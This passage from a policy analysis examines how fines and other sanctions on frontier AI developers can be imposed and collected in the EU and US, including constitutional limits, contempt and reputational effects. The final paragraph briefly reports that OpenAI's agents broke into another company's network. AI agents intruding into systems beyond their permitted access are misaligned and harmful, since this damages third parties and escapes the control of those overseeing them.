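Collecting the money has been much harder, particularly in Ireland, where many American companies have their European headquarters. By September 2026 the Irish regulator had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, or 0.4 per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). WhatsApp's fine from 2021 was still pending. By January 2026 the regulator had collected just €125,000 of the more than €530 million it imposed in 2025, according to the newspaper's *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026).

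Most of the gap comes from Irish procedure. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Decisions* page, a company owes nothing until a court confirms the fine, and the regulator can't collect it during an appeal. If a company can earn 8 per cent a year on its money, paying a fine five years late makes it about a third cheaper.

A court can annul a fine even when it agrees that the company broke the law. Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 over targeted advertising. In March 2026 a court annulled the fine because the regulator had not carried out its analysis properly, according to Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026). Paperjam reported that the court largely upheld the finding that Amazon had broken the law and sent the case back for the regulator to consider a new sanction.

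The AI Act should avoid the Irish bottleneck because the European Commission imposes the fines itself. An appeal to the EU courts doesn't normally suspend payment, although companies can often provide a bank guarantee instead. Large fines will probably still lead to long disputes. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case in 2009, and an EU court annulled the fine 13 years later.

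### Constitutional limits in the United States

The Eighth Amendment bans excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the government wanted to keep $357,144 in cash that a man had failed to declare when leaving the country. The Supreme Court ruled against it because the sum was "grossly disproportional" to a reporting offence that had caused little harm. The Court hasn't decided whether the ban protects companies.

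If it does, the $1 million daily minimum in S. 2938 is vulnerable when the developer is small and the breach is minor. A company with $500 million in revenue that handed over a harmless model's training records 100 days late would owe at least $100 million. A 3 per cent fine on a very large company that hid a dangerous model would be much easier to defend. Congress would reduce the risk by setting a high maximum and letting judges consider the company's size and the danger.

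The Seventh Amendment's right to a jury affects who may impose a fine. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own in-house judges to impose civil penalties for fraud. The Court relied mainly on the fact that civil penalties punish, and also noted that the charge closely resembled traditional fraud. The Court recognises an exception for "public rights", such as tax collection and immigration, but warned against applying it too broadly. Congress could argue that the exception covers a duty to show officials a model, because that duty has no close equivalent in old common law, but courts might well reject that argument.

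A June 2026 Supreme Court ruling offers a safer design for fines. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Federal Communications Commission had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million over its handling of customers' location data. The Court upheld the procedure 8–1 because the order wasn't binding. A company can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department must then prove the whole case again before a jury. Until the department wins, the company owes no interest, and the commission can't use the unpaid fine against the company.

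The FRONTIER Act and Warner's July bill leave enforcement to the attorney general, which fits these rulings. S. 2938 doesn't specify who imposes the fine, and a court would probably reject one the Energy Department imposed on its own authority. The Seventh Amendment doesn't apply to the states, so New York's office can still charge developers $1,000 a day for missing filings.

Relying on lawsuits lowers the chance that a developer pays a fine. A trial takes time, and the Justice Department might decline to bring a case because it has other priorities or the president favours the company. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could let an agency bring its own cases in court. For frontier AI, that would allow the officials who requested a model to sue a developer that refused to provide it.

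### Sanctions other than fines

Suspension costs a large developer far more than any daily fine in these bills. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns $137 million a day, so losing a tenth of its sales would cost nearly 14 times as much as a fine of $1 million a day. But courts can delay suspensions too. Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 and ordered it to stop sending Europeans' data to China. The High Court put that order on hold and later asked the regulator to reassess it, according to Mondaq's *Spotlight On The Irish Data Protection Commission’s Annual Report*.

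Losing government contracts is a weaker threat than it sounds. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded four AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, contracts worth up to $200 million each, or 0.4 per cent of $50 billion. After the Pentagon banned Anthropic in February 2026, the company's quarterly revenue more than doubled, from about $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion. A court had partly protected Anthropic by then, so this doesn't fully test the effect of a ban. A ban that also covered the government's contractors could do much more harm.

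Personal liability affects executives in a way corporate fines do not, because a company can't serve a manager's prison sentence. The FRONTIER Act reserves prison for people who wilfully defy a suspension order. Congress could also require a named executive to certify each safety report, as it did for company accounts after the Enron scandal. Prosecutors would still have to prove what that executive knew, and the acquittal in the 737 MAX case suggests this is difficult in a large organisation.

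Damages can be much larger than fines. Anthropic's operating costs for 2025 included $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies of their books. That was about a third of its revenue that year and 1,500 times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The sum was so large partly because copyright law counts each book separately. Refusing to admit testers has no such obvious victims. People may sue after a disaster, but damages would come too late to prevent it. Vague injuries also bring small awards. According to DLA Piper's account of privacy cases, Ireland's Supreme Court expects awards for distress alone to be "very, very modest".

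The government could also take back what a developer earned by breaking the rules. JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026) reports that in June the Court held that courts can order a wrongdoer to give up illegal profits even if no victim can show a financial loss. The case concerned a trader in cheap shares, and a frontier AI law would have to authorise the remedy. The government would also have to estimate how much a developer earned by launching a month early. If a developer sometimes escapes punishment, it still gains on average when only the profit is taken back, so the remedy works better alongside a fine.

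### The case for modest fines

Supporters of modest fines can argue that the fine is only the first step. If a developer refuses access, the government can ask a judge to order access, and a company that defies the order is in contempt of court. In 2023 a federal judge fined Twitter $50,000 for the first day it delayed handing over records from Donald Trump's account, with the fine doubling each day. Twitter complied three days late and paid $350,000. At that rate, the total would have passed $1.5 billion on the fifteenth day. The FRONTIER Act lets the attorney general seek an order requiring compliance, so its $1 million maximum understates what prolonged defiance could cost. SB 53 doesn't mention such orders, so the argument is weaker in California.

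Companies also have reputations to protect. The telephone carriers in the AT&T case told the Supreme Court that no carrier wants to "thumb its nose at its principal regulator". In *Regulation by Shame* (2020), Matthew Johnson studied press releases about American workplaces with serious safety violations and found that one release improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as 210 inspections would have. By that logic, California weakens its law by keeping incident reports confidential and removing companies' names from its annual summaries.

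But concern for reputation protects some people better than others. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin found in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008) that American companies caught misstating their accounts lost over 7.5 times as much through damaged reputations as through legal penalties. In 2005, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that companies that committed environmental violations suffered almost no reputational loss beyond the legal costs. Investors avoid a company that has lied to them, but customers may not leave over pollution that harms other people.

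A developer that withholds a dangerous model from testers mostly endangers people who aren't its customers, so its customers may not punish it either. OpenAI's revenue reportedly grew by about 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the quarter in which it disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's network. Revenue might have grown faster without the break-in, but losing some growth would hardly persuade a developer to wait a month for government testers.
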